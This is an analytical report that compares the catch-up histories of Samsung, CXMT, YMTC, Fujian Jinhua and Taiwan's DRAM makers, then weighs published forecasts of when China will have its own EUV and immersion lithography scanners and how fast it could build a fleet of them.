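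Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years, according to *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015). When Samsung's 64K chips reached the market, Japanese companies allegedly cut prices to drive Korean companies out. Samsung responded by spending more. Its chip division invested 40% of its revenue between 1987 and 1992, about twice the industry average. From 1988 to 1991 it put $396 million a year into DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, which invested the most of any Japanese company.

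Other Samsung businesses covered the losses. The Korean government gave little help at first. A state research institute advised that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million and a large home market, and Korea had neither.

Samsung also made good technical choices. Around 1990 the industry was moving from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Shin calculates that an 8-inch line cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but produced 1.8 times as much. Samsung moved early, during a recession when toolmakers were offering large discounts, and paid only 1.2 times as much, so its equipment cost per chip fell by a third.

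The second choice was where to put the capacitors, which hold each bit as electric charge and no longer fitted side by side on the chip's surface. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, buried them in the silicon, while Samsung stacked them on top. Burying them lowered yields, and Toshiba and NEC had to switch to stacking halfway through development.

Samsung had some luck too. A trade agreement between the United States and Japan in 1986 effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. Prices of 256K chips, which would normally have kept falling, instead rose slightly for three years, giving Samsung time to recover some of its investment.

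Samsung developed its 4M and 16M chips at nearly the same time, which Shin considers central to its strategy. Japanese companies had earlier tried to match each generation of American chips, but the Americans had moved on by the time they succeeded. The Japanese companies caught up after they began working on the current and next generations together. Samsung copied this method and in 1991 became the first company to mass-produce 16M chips, although Toshiba had made a sample slightly earlier.

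Later newcomers had a harder time because Samsung kept investing after it took the lead. Between 1993 and 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as the average of its four main Japanese rivals. DRAM also became more complicated. A chip had to meet about ten technical standards in the early 1990s and about 330 a decade later, which favoured the companies that helped write the standards.

### What CXMT inherited

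In 2016, Zhu Yiming, a Chinese chip entrepreneur, and the city government of Hefei started the project that became CXMT. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron controlled the memory business by then and would not license their technology to a Chinese rival. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how CXMT instead used technology from the remains of Qimonda, a German company and leading European DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

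CXMT's managers have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In December 2019, the company also licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents from a Canadian firm that had bought them. The most useful idea in the patents was to sink the gate of each memory cell's transistor into a trench, which makes the cell smaller and reduces leakage. All three leading companies use this design.

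The documents described a process that was already years old, so CXMT needed people to improve it. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years developing memory at Qimonda and its parent companies, and Ping Er-xuan, who had worked at Micron. It also recruited heavily in Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

Hefei's investment companies provided 14.4 billion of CXMT's first 18 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) and kept funding it through nearly a decade of losses. In 2023 CXMT's production costs were more than twice its revenue. It made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating more than $5 billion in losses.

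AI companies then bought so much memory that prices soared. CXMT's revenue reached $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*), twice its revenue for all of 2025. But profits in a shortage are poor evidence of technical skill. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, while its prices rose by 57%. Wang and colleagues estimate that its cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, is over 30% higher than its rivals'.

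### How far behind CXMT is

CXMT began selling its first DRAM in 2019, three years after it was set up. It moved to DDR5 in late 2024, using its fourth-generation process, G4. The three leaders began mass-producing comparable DDR5 chips in 2021, so TechInsights, as quoted by SemiWiki, put the gap at three years.

The gap is larger when measured by manufacturing process. DDR5 specifies how a memory chip communicates with a processor, and companies can make DDR5 chips on several generations of process. CXMT's G4 process is equivalent to the industry's 1z, which the leaders introduced in 2019, so CXMT was about five years behind. Its next process, G5, entered mass production in September 2026. Wang and colleagues consider G5 equivalent to 1a, which Micron introduced in January 2021, more than five and a half years earlier. The leaders have since moved on to 1b and 1c, so CXMT is two generations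 behind and is not obviously getting closer.

G5 is still a considerable achievement. In February 2025 DIGITIMES cited a forecast that CXMT would have samples in the second half of 2026, but CXMT was already mass-producing G5 by then. *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the company's claim that each wafer holds at least 50% more dies than before. That figure includes any dies that do not work.

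Zhang and Tao (2026) report in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* that the finest pattern in G5 has a half-pitch of 11.95 nm, so its lines repeat about every 24 nm. CXMT prints them without EUV by doubling a coarser grid twice. SMIC uses the same method for the tightest wires in its N+3 process, which repeat every 32.5 nm, so CXMT's lines are about a quarter closer together.

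Micron made its 1a and 1b generations without EUV and adopted it only for the next one. CXMT therefore has one more generation ahead of it that another company has already made without EUV. SMIC was in the same position at 7 nm, and it has not gained on TSMC since.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of 8 to 16 DRAM dies. Thousands of vertical connections let the stack exchange data with the processor much faster than ordinary memory can. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that making HBM requires good DRAM dies, a base die that routes the signals, and packaging that joins them. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of HBM and additional equipment for making it, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

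Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT looks less than three years behind. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's version performs more like HBM3, which SK Hynix introduced in 2022. Samsung is already selling HBM4.

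Much of the difficulty comes from stacking the dies. For a simpler product, a stack of eight HBM3 dies, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's dies are good and that 70% of the finished stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%. The 70% figure implies that each die has about a 96% chance of being added without a fault. At that rate, only 59% of 12-die stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

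CXMT has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits and currently earns more. Wang and colleagues expect it to use about 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, mainly because the government wants it to. China's AI chip designers badly need HBM, and several, including Huawei, have raised prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs have risen. As of late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei sells processors with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

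### YMTC and the 2022 restrictions

YMTC, also founded in 2016, makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Modern NAND stacks its memory cells in layers. A manufacturer can store more data by adding layers, so it has less need to print finer lines. The harder steps are depositing hundreds of even films and etching narrow holes straight through all of them, which require different machines from lithography.

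YMTC came within a few months of the leading memory-chip makers in six years. Its main invention, Xtacking, puts the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two, so YMTC can use the best process for each. The company reached volume production of 64-layer chips in 2019. By 2022 Apple was evaluating its 128-layer chips for iPhones sold in China, and YMTC was offering them for 20% less than its competitors, according to Asia Times. In November 2022 TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a product on sale, four months after Micron introduced its own 232-layer chips.

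The US government put YMTC on its trade blacklist the next month. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to it, which Alper's *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (2022) described as hard to get. Apple decided YMTC was too risky a supplier, according to SiliconANGLE's *US to add Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory Tech and dozens of others* (2022). TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) warned that the company might have to leave the market.

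YMTC grew after the restrictions came in. The South China Morning Post put its share of the world market at 5 to 6% when they began, and CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* gives its share of shipments as 13% in the third quarter of 2025. YMTC had reached about 270 layers by early 2025, shortly after SK Hynix began production with 321, so it has stayed within about one generation of the leaders.

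YMTC probably survived because it already had a working process and a running factory when it lost access to American tools. It was also lucky to make NAND, which depends most on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, and much less on the scanners that China cannot make. YMTC lost a very large customer because of the restrictions, which must also have raised its costs, but it kept developing new generations of NAND.

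YMTC is preparing to assemble HBM stacks with local partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that US rules from December 2024 already put especially strict limits on XMC, the YMTC subsidiary that develops HBM.

### Fujian Jinhua loses its tools and its engineers

A third Chinese memory company, Fujian Jinhua, was also founded in 2016. It had no technology of its own and relied on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop a DRAM process and send about 300 engineers. By 2018 its $6 billion factory was within months of full production, according to Air Freight News.

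That October the US government barred American companies from supplying Jinhua. Prosecutors then charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron. Foreign suppliers left the factory, UMC broke up its development team, and over 200 of the engineers went home. BusinessDay reported that Jinhua was left without people who knew how to start up and run DRAM production. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* said Jinhua would stop production by March 2019, when its imported materials ran out.

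UMC later pleaded guilty, and the US Department of Justice said UMC had stolen the secrets to help China become self-sufficient in memory. An American court acquitted Jinhua in 2024 (Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024)), but by then the company had lost more than five years. In January 2026 TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Jinhua as working on a small scale on HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory.

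YMTC's experience suggests that the timing of Jinhua's loss of American tools was at least as important as the loss itself, though Jinhua is often cited as proof that a chipmaker cannot survive without them. Jinhua lost the tools before it had a product, and it lost its engineers in the same few months, so nobody can say which loss would have been enough on its own to make it fail.

### Taiwan's DRAM makers

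Taiwanese memory-chip makers failed to catch up even though they faced no export controls. Nanya, Powerchip and ProMOS entered the business in the mid-1990s with good engineers and unrestricted access to foreign equipment. They licensed their processes from companies such as Infineon, Elpida and Micron. A licence got them into production quickly, but by the time they had mastered one generation, the licensor was usually working on the next, and they had to buy another licence.

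Samsung had also started by buying technology, but it designed its own 1M chip only three years after buying Micron's designs, and it never depended on a technology supplier again. The Taiwanese companies spent too little on their own research to do the same, and they had no larger group like Samsung's to cover years of losses.

Taiwan's DRAM makers were in a weak position when prices collapsed in 2008. ProMOS and Powerchip both left the standard DRAM business within a few years. In 2016, Micron bought Inotera, a large factory that Nanya had part-owned. Nanya survives and now develops its own processes, but has only a small market share. *CXMT's DDR5/LPDDR5 upgrade challenges international manufacturers, Nanya siren concerns* (Han and Chen, July 2025) reported that the quality of CXMT's latest samples nearly matched Nanya's, when CXMT was nine years old and Nanya thirty.

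### Catch-up times compared

| Company | Entry | Years to first product | Years to within one generation of the leader | Years to leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (DRAM) | 1983 | 1 | 1–3 | 9 |
| YMTC (NAND) | 2016 | 3 | 6 | Not after 10 |
| CXMT (DRAM) | 2016 | 3 | Not after 10 | Not after 10 |
| Fujian Jinhua (DRAM) | 2016 | Stopped after 2–3, restarted at small scale | Not after 10 | Not after 10 |
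| Taiwan's DRAM makers | Mid-1990s | 1–2, with licensed processes | Only with licensed processes | Never |

The figures in the Samsung row depend on the starting date. Samsung took nine years to make its first DRAM and 18 to lead the market, counting from 1974, when it bought into Korea Semiconductor. CXMT and YMTC were new companies, but both could hire people who had spent their careers in memory chips, so 2016 is a fairer starting point for them.

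Every company that kept its tools made its first product quickly. Later results vary widely and depend more on money and the ability to develop the next process than on how fast the company started. Samsung's nine years is the best result in the table, so it is not a typical figure. Shin counts only two changes of leadership in the memory business in more than five decades, from the United States to Japan and then from Japan to Korea.

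### How well the comparison fits logic chips

Memory chips are standard products, so a computer maker can replace Samsung's DDR5 with CXMT's if CXMT's meets the same specification and costs less. A company that moves a processor to SMIC or Rapidus, by contrast, has to redesign it first. A new memory company can therefore sell its first good chips almost at once, and the sales help pay for the next generation.

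Memory is also easier to make in some ways, because most of the chip is the same cell repeated billions of times. Doubling works best on regular lines, which helps explain how CXMT can print finer lines than SMIC with the same kind of scanner. The repetition also makes defects easier to repair. If chips had one serious defect on average, the Poisson formula implies that a processor that needed every circuit would have a yield of 37%, while a memory chip with enough spare cells to replace any two faulty areas would have a yield of 92%. Real chips fall between these extremes, because spare cells cannot fix a memory chip's control circuits, and designers of AI chips can switch off a few faulty cores.

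TSMC is the best comparison for logic chips. It was founded in 1987 with a process from a Taiwanese state laboratory and could buy any tool it wanted. It overtook Intel 31 years later, with its 7 nm process in 2018. TSMC did not aim to lead from the start, so a determined rival might catch up faster, but doing so in nine years would be remarkable.

Several parts of the memory story apply to SMIC. Samsung lost money for seven years and CXMT for nine, and each had an owner willing to keep funding it. China's government has been similarly willing to fund SMIC. CXMT and SMIC are also about equally far behind, each trailing the leaders in process technology by five years or more.

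Rapidus is more like the Taiwanese companies than like Samsung. It has bought a process from IBM, and its success will depend mainly on whether it can develop the next one itself.

### Why memory says little about lithography

Samsung bought almost all of its chipmaking equipment and materials. In 1989, when Korea was already a major DRAM producer, it imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of the materials. Shin explains that Korea, unlike Japan, lacked a machinery industry developed enough to catch up in chipmaking equipment and DRAM at the same time. Korea has led the memory business for over two decades but still does not make advanced scanners. Its success is evidence of how fast a company can learn to use the leaders' tools, but not of how long it takes to build them.

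Trial and error is also easier for a memory-chip maker than for a scanner maker. CXMT was processing 290,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia, so it could try a change on thousands of wafers and have the results in about three months. Aishengna plans to build about 20 immersion scanners in 2027, so it will have far fewer chances to find out what goes wrong, and each mistake will cost millions of dollars to correct.

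The memory makers' record is more useful for judging export controls. Losing American tools stopped Jinhua months before full production but did not stop YMTC, which had been selling chips for three years. China's immersion scanners and EUV machines are still at Jinhua's stage, with prototypes or first deliveries but no established product. Restricting their foreign parts, such as the Japanese components in Aishengna's scanners, would therefore do more damage now than after the machines enter regular production.

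## Published forecasts and how they were made

Published dates for Chinese EUV range from 2027 to 2044. Much of the spread arises because some forecasts are for a single working machine and others are for steady production of 5 nm chips. Forecasters also disagree about how fast China can move.

### Counting years in ASML's history

The most explicit forecast, published by AI Futures Project in June 2026, takes base rates from the history of lithography in two ways. The first measures how long the world's chip industry needed to turn a technology into commercial chips, then adds that time to the year China began working on it. The second matches China's best machine to an earlier ASML machine and adds the years that ASML and its customers needed from that point.

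| Milestone and method | Time it took originally | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm chips with EUV, whole industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 or 2044 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV, matched machine | 12 years (2008–2020) or 14 (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2037 or 2039 |
| 7 nm with immersion, whole industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm with immersion, whole industry | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011 | 2038 |
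| 7 nm with immersion, matched machine | 8 years (2007–2015) or 11 (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2033 or 2036 |

For EUV, AI Futures Project starts the industry's timeline with the American consortium EUV LLC and ends it with TSMC's first 5 nm chips. It starts China's timeline in either 2015, when the Made in China 2025 plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei took on a central role. For immersion, it starts the industry's timeline with either the first DUV research machine, which Nikon delivered in 1988, or ASML's first DUV product in 1991. It uses SMEE, which began work in 2002 and had its first 248 nm machine in 2011, to represent China. It takes the middle of each range as its median, which gives 2041 and 2038 for EUV and about 2035 for immersion by either method.

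One method can serve as a check on the other. ASML shipped its demonstration machines 9 to 11 years after 1997. At the same pace, a Chinese programme that started in 2015 would have had one between 2024 and 2026, and one that started in 2021 would have one between 2030 and 2032. The Shenzhen prototype appeared in 2025, so either China began before 2021 or it has moved more than twice as fast as ASML since then. Either way, adding ASML's full 23 years to 2021 makes little sense. Reuters, in a text carried by SemiWiki, describes a six-year government initiative, which implies a start in about 2019 and a date of 2042. That date has the same problem to a lesser degree, since ASML's pace from 2019 would put the prototype between 2028 and 2030.

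This check assumes that the prototype matches ASML's demonstration machines, though on the public evidence it is less advanced. If it does not reach that level until 2028, the second method gives 2040 to 2042 instead of 2037 to 2039.

The ranges also understate the uncertainty. They account for uncertainty about which dates to use but not about China's speed, because a single precedent cannot show how much speed varies. If China took 30% less time than ASML from its prototype onwards, 5 nm chips would arrive between 2033 and 2035; if it took 30% more, they would arrive between 2041 and 2043. ASML is also the only company that succeeded. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV too but gave up, so a base rate that counted all three would include some chance that China never succeeds, although China's government is much less likely than Nikon's shareholders to stop funding the work.

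For immersion, the 2032 date has the weakest support. Nikon had a finished research machine in 1988, while SMEE had nothing in 2002, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that SMEE started more from scratch than ASML did. China's progress since then fits the later date better. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 13 years after its first DUV product. Adding 13 years to SMEE's 2011 machine gives 2024, and SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner by September 2025. Counting from 1988 for ASML and 2002 for SMEE would have put the Chinese scanner in 2018.

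2038 is not necessarily the best estimate. TSMC spent some of the 14 years between 2004 and 2018 serving the market, releasing several nodes as its customers wanted them, whereas a Chinese toolmaker can aim directly for 7 nm.

### Patents as a measure of progress

UBS analysts led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies examined Chinese patent filings on light sources and lasers and judged them about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, some 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production (Bloomberg, relayed by The Next Web and TrendForce). The same 15-year gap would put Chinese mass production in 2041. UBS says only that China is unlikely to have viable EUV machines within a decade, so its forecast allows for China moving somewhat faster than ASML did.

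Patents have the advantage of being public, whereas the Shenzhen project is secret. But a patent describes how a device should work and need not show that anyone can build it to the right tolerance or keep it running. Companies also keep some of their best work out of patents. If Cymer did so in 2004, UBS would be comparing what China publishes with only part of what China's rivals knew, which would make China look more advanced than it is. Secrecy in Shenzhen would make China look less advanced than it is.

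The result also depends on which subject the patents cover. China has made its most visible progress in light sources and lasers, while its EUV mirrors seem to be further behind. A study of patents on mirror polishing and measurement might therefore match China to an earlier year.

### Analysts and executives

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gave one of the more optimistic expert forecasts on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He also expected it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be able to make many. He said ASML took five to seven years to go from working laboratory machines to mass production in a fab. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, only slightly before AI Futures Project's earliest date.

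Patel also guessed that China might build about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, calling this "a shot in the dark". That would be more than twice the roughly 45 a year that China imported between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. He compared his figure with the hundreds of DUV machines ASML makes each year. ASML's total includes dry scanners, so his may too. Some Chinese machines still use Japanese lenses and stages, and Patel said China would have to replace these parts before it could call the machines domestic.

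ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV, according to 凤凰网. ASML's chief executive had given the same figure two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. If the earlier figure had been a forecast of when China would catch up, the later one should have been 8 to 13 years. Either China has kept pace with the leaders without gaining on them, or 10 to 15 years is a round number that nobody has updated. The range doesn't match the most direct measurements. SMIC's latest chips are about five years behind TSMC's in density, and China's EUV prototype is 17 to 19 years behind ASML's demonstration machines.

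Zeiss has given a similar estimate. 권 (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*, reports that Frank Rohmund, the head of its chip business, called 15 years reasonable for China to develop its own EUV machines, which would mean about 2041, though he added that China's pace was hard to gauge. Rohmund is well placed to judge how long it takes to learn to make the mirrors, but he has no inside knowledge of the Changchun institute.

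Both companies have an interest in how governments read these estimates. Rohmund said that further limits on DUV sales would only speed up Chinese innovation. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument about the MATCH Act (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet would rather keep selling China older technology than cut it off. A long estimate helps their case, because sales seem less dangerous if China is 15 years from a rival machine, so it makes sense to look for similar estimates from people who don't sell scanners.

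Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said in April 2026 that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to develop a system for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) misstates the period as "this decade" in its headline, the same mistake The Next Web made with UBS's forecast.

### Panels and crowds

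Georgetown's CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts in 2021, asking when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. AI Futures Project criticises that wording. China could supply all its own fabs with slow, expensive scanners and still not be internationally competitive. The survey is more useful for understanding what limits China's progress, since the experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment.

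RAND, an American research institute, wrote much more specific questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour for EUV machines, to be met before 1 January 2030. Its *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) set a threshold of 140 wafers an hour for ArFi (193 nm immersion) machines, to be met before 1 January 2026. Each threshold was about half the speed of a recent ASML model, and machines used only for research or demonstration did not count.

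| RAND question | Crowd in early November 2024 | Crowd at the close, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 140 wafers an hour, before 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| EUV, 90 wafers an hour, before 2030 | 32% | 45% |

The early November figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). Both probabilities rose by 12 or 13 points in under four weeks. RAND did not score these questions, so the forecasters had little incentive to be careful.

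The immersion deadline has passed. At the end of 2025 Yuliangsheng had at most a few machines in tests, and nobody had shown that they could process 140 wafers an hour. Such forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The crowd's final forecast of 37% scores 0.14. Its early November forecast of 25% would have scored 0.06, so the crowd became less accurate after that.

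The 45% for EUV looks too high as well. By the earlier throughput calculation, a machine needs a source of about 200 W to process 90 wafers an hour. ASML reached that power on a development machine in early 2016, 8 to 10 years after its demonstration tools. China would have to reach it within about five years of its prototype, and then put the source into a machine fit for production.

RAND planned from the start to compare the crowd with its own analysts, according to Ying Yi Dang, who developed the questions with the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the crowd's forecasts with those from an expert workshop that used the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had, according to a 2026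 summary by ThinkTankWeekly. Only the immersion question had reached its deadline by then, so this result is weak evidence on whether experts will also do better on EUV.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus are far more optimistic. In June 2026 they gave an 87% chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process that uses EUV photolithography before 2033. ASML and its customers took 11 to 13 years to get from demonstration machines to commercial chips, and China would have less than eight. The machine would not have to be Chinese, though, so the forecast could also come true if ASML regained permission to sell EUV scanners to China.

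A separate Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), covers only the marketing of a machine. The forecast was 80% in November 2025 and 90% in June 2026. A company can market a machine long before a fab can use it in production, as ASML did with the NXE:3100.

Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) has the loosest wording. AI Futures Project points out that the answer depends on what counts as a "fully functional" machine, and that one prototype might be enough. The forecasters seem to have had the same doubt. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would happen before mid-September 2025, which makes sense only if a laboratory machine could count. Their median was then November 2027, and by June 2026 it had moved to May 2027.

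Metaculus's questions about nodes have a similar fault. Forecasters gave a 75% chance that China would reach 3 nm or below by 2030, but SMIC could call almost any process 3 nm. They gave only a 21% chance that a Chinese fab would have a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. Even density is disputable, since Huawei already claims 155 million for a chip that SemiAnalysis measured at 113 million.

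### The forecasts sorted by milestone

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A working Chinese EUV machine | Metaculus | Median May 2027 |
| A working Chinese EUV machine | Patel | By 2030 |
| EUV machine that can process 90 wafers an hour | RAND's crowd | 45% before 2030 |
| Volume production with EUV in a Chinese fab | Metaculus | 87% before 2033 |
| Volume production with EUV in a Chinese fab | Patel | 2035–2037, by adding his five to seven years |
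| EUV machine fit for volume production | UBS, Ahn | Unlikely before 2036 |
| China's own EUV machines | Rohmund | About 2041 |
| 5 nm chips made commercially with Chinese EUV | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 |
| High-volume production of immersion machines | UBS | 2028–2031 |
| Fully domestic DUV machines | Patel | By 2030 |
| Commercial 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines | AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 |

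The forecasts disagree much less when arranged in this order. Nearly all the analysts and engineers expect volume production with Chinese EUV machines in the second half of the 2030s or the early 2040s, while Metaculus and RAND's crowd forecasters are the exceptions.

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI Futures Project, UBS and Patel all use ASML's history as a benchmark for China. If that history is a poor guide, all three forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

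### Whether the July report changes the immersion forecast

AI Futures Project forecast that China would need until the mid-2030s to make commercial 7 nm chips on its own scanners. A month later, news came out that Aishengna had started making immersion scanners, about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. This does not necessarily mean the forecast date should be earlier, because Aishengna's scanner is a 28 nm machine with no published overlay or speed.

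AI Futures Project had also expected progress of this kind, forecasting that Yuliangsheng would have a machine like ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML took 7 years to get from the NXT:1950i, released in 2008, to a scanner suited to 7 nm, and TSMC was selling 7 nm chips 3 years later. If Aishengna's scanner reached the NXT:1950i's level in 2026, the same intervals would give a scanner suited to 7 nm in 2033 and 7 nm chips on sale in 2036, exactly the original range. AI Futures Project dates the NXT:1950i to 2009, which would make both dates a year earlier. If Aishengna's machine is closer to ASML's first immersion scanner, from 2004, the dates become 2037 and 2040.

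The July report weakens the case for using SMEE as a stand-in for China. Yuliangsheng had a scanner in tests at SMIC three years after its founding, while SMEE has worked on lithography since 2002 without selling an immersion machine. SMEE's work may still have helped, since Aishengna reportedly took in some of its engineers.

After the July report, UBS forecast high-volume immersion production between 2028 and 2031. That forecast depends more on output. "High volume" has no agreed threshold, but 100 machines a year would be close to ASML's current 130. If Aishengna builds 20 in 2027 and raises output by 50% a year, it will pass 100 in 2031. At 30% a year, it would build 57 in 2031. Aishengna would need to raise output by 71% a year to reach Patel's figure of 100 in 2030 by itself.

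Stock market analysts were calm about the news, according to CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026), which appeared less than a week after ASML's shares fell. AI Futures Project advises watching whether chipmakers put domestic scanners into production, rather than what toolmakers announce. If SMIC used Aishengna's machines on critical 7 nm layers before 2030, that would be a good reason to move the immersion forecast several years earlier.

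### Official targets and what came of them

China's targets are also forecasts of a kind, and some are old enough to check. CSIS lists five targets for chipmaking equipment from the Made in China 2025 technical roadmap.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines domestic | Before 2020 | Missed |
| Half of equipment for 90–32 nm domestic | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
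| 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm domestic | Before 2025 | Probably missed |
| Domestic immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | At least nine months late |
| Domestic EUV machines | Before 2030 | One prototype, no chips |

Nobody publishes localization rates by node, so the second and third results are inferences. The domestic share of all equipment was only 16 to 25% in 2024, depending on the estimate, and Chinese tools are more common on old lines than on advanced ones.

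How late China was in meeting its immersion target depends on what counts as meeting it. China was about nine months late if having a machine in tests at SMIC is enough, and about a year and a half late if small-scale production has to have started. If the machine has to print saleable chips, China still hadn't met the target nearly two years after the deadline.

An earlier target had worse results. In 2002 the state contracted SMEE to produce a dry 193 nm scanner under its 863 Program for advanced technology. SMEE fell well short, the government had to renew the effort in 2008, and the scanner has never sold steadily. SMEE's 248 nm scanner sold a little better, bringing in about $50 million in the early 2010s before the company discontinued it for lack of interest.

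Officials have had more success with targets that average across many types of equipment. China beat its 2025 target for the domestic share of equipment according to the industry association's count, but missed it according to Bernstein's lower count. A fab can raise its average by buying more Chinese cleaning machines, whereas meeting a lithography target requires one product that is very difficult to make.

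Given this record, an official date for lithography is best read as the earliest date a first machine might exist. The government's goal of working EUV chips by 2028 and the insiders' estimate of 2030 both refer to this kind of first result. Reuters contrasted the 2030 estimate with analysts' view that China would need a decade to match the West on chips, but making a few working chips on a prototype would not match the West. A 2030 demonstration is compatible with every analyst's forecast in the table above.

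### From the first machine to a fleet

None of these dates is an estimate of when China would have as many EUV machines as TSMC, Samsung and ASML's other EUV customers combined. ASML delivered 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to Fouquet's interview.

Patel's figures allow an estimate of the total number of EUV machines. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives a requirement of 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI computing and ASML output of about 100 machines a year by 2030. Another summary of the same episode gives a ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, which implies a world fleet of about 700 machines. Subtracting four years of deliveries at roughly 90 a year leaves about 350 at the end of 2026.

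Suppose that a Chinese company delivers five production machines in its first year, as many as Aishengna planned for its immersion scanners, and that output then grows at a steady rate g. After n years the fleet is:

fleet = 5 × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) ÷ g

ASML's growth suggests two rates to try. Its deliveries are rising by about 50% in 2026, and it plans a further increase of 28 to 30% in 2027.

| Size of fleet | Years at 30% growth | Years at 50% growth |
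|---|---|---|
| 20 machines | 3 | 3 |
| 100 machines | 8 | 6 |
| 350 machines (ASML's fleet in 2026) | 12 | 9 |
| 700 machines (ASML's fleet in 2030) | 15 | 11 |

ASML took about ten years, from 2017 to 2026, to build its present fleet, which is between the figures in the two columns. The faster rate becomes hard to believe towards the end. To reach 700 machines in 11 years, the Chinese company would have to build nearly 290 in the last year, more than four times ASML's current output.

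At ASML's pace, China would ship its first production machine between 2034 and 2036. It would then have 350 machines between 2042 and 2044 at the faster rate, or between 2045 and 2047 at the slower one. If it shipped the first in 2030, it would reach 350 in 2038 or 2041. If each Chinese scanner did half the work of an ASML machine, China would need 700 to equal ASML's 2026 fleet, which would take another two or three years.

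Even a much smaller fleet would matter for AI. By Patel's ratio, 20 machines as fast as ASML's could supply nearly 6 gigawatts of AI computing a year, or nearly 3 at half that speed. Patel says OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Chinese 5 nm chips would do less work per gigawatt than the newer chips his ratio assumes, and some machines would have to make phone processors. At ASML's pace, China could have 20 machines about three years after its first production machine, or between 2036 and 2038.

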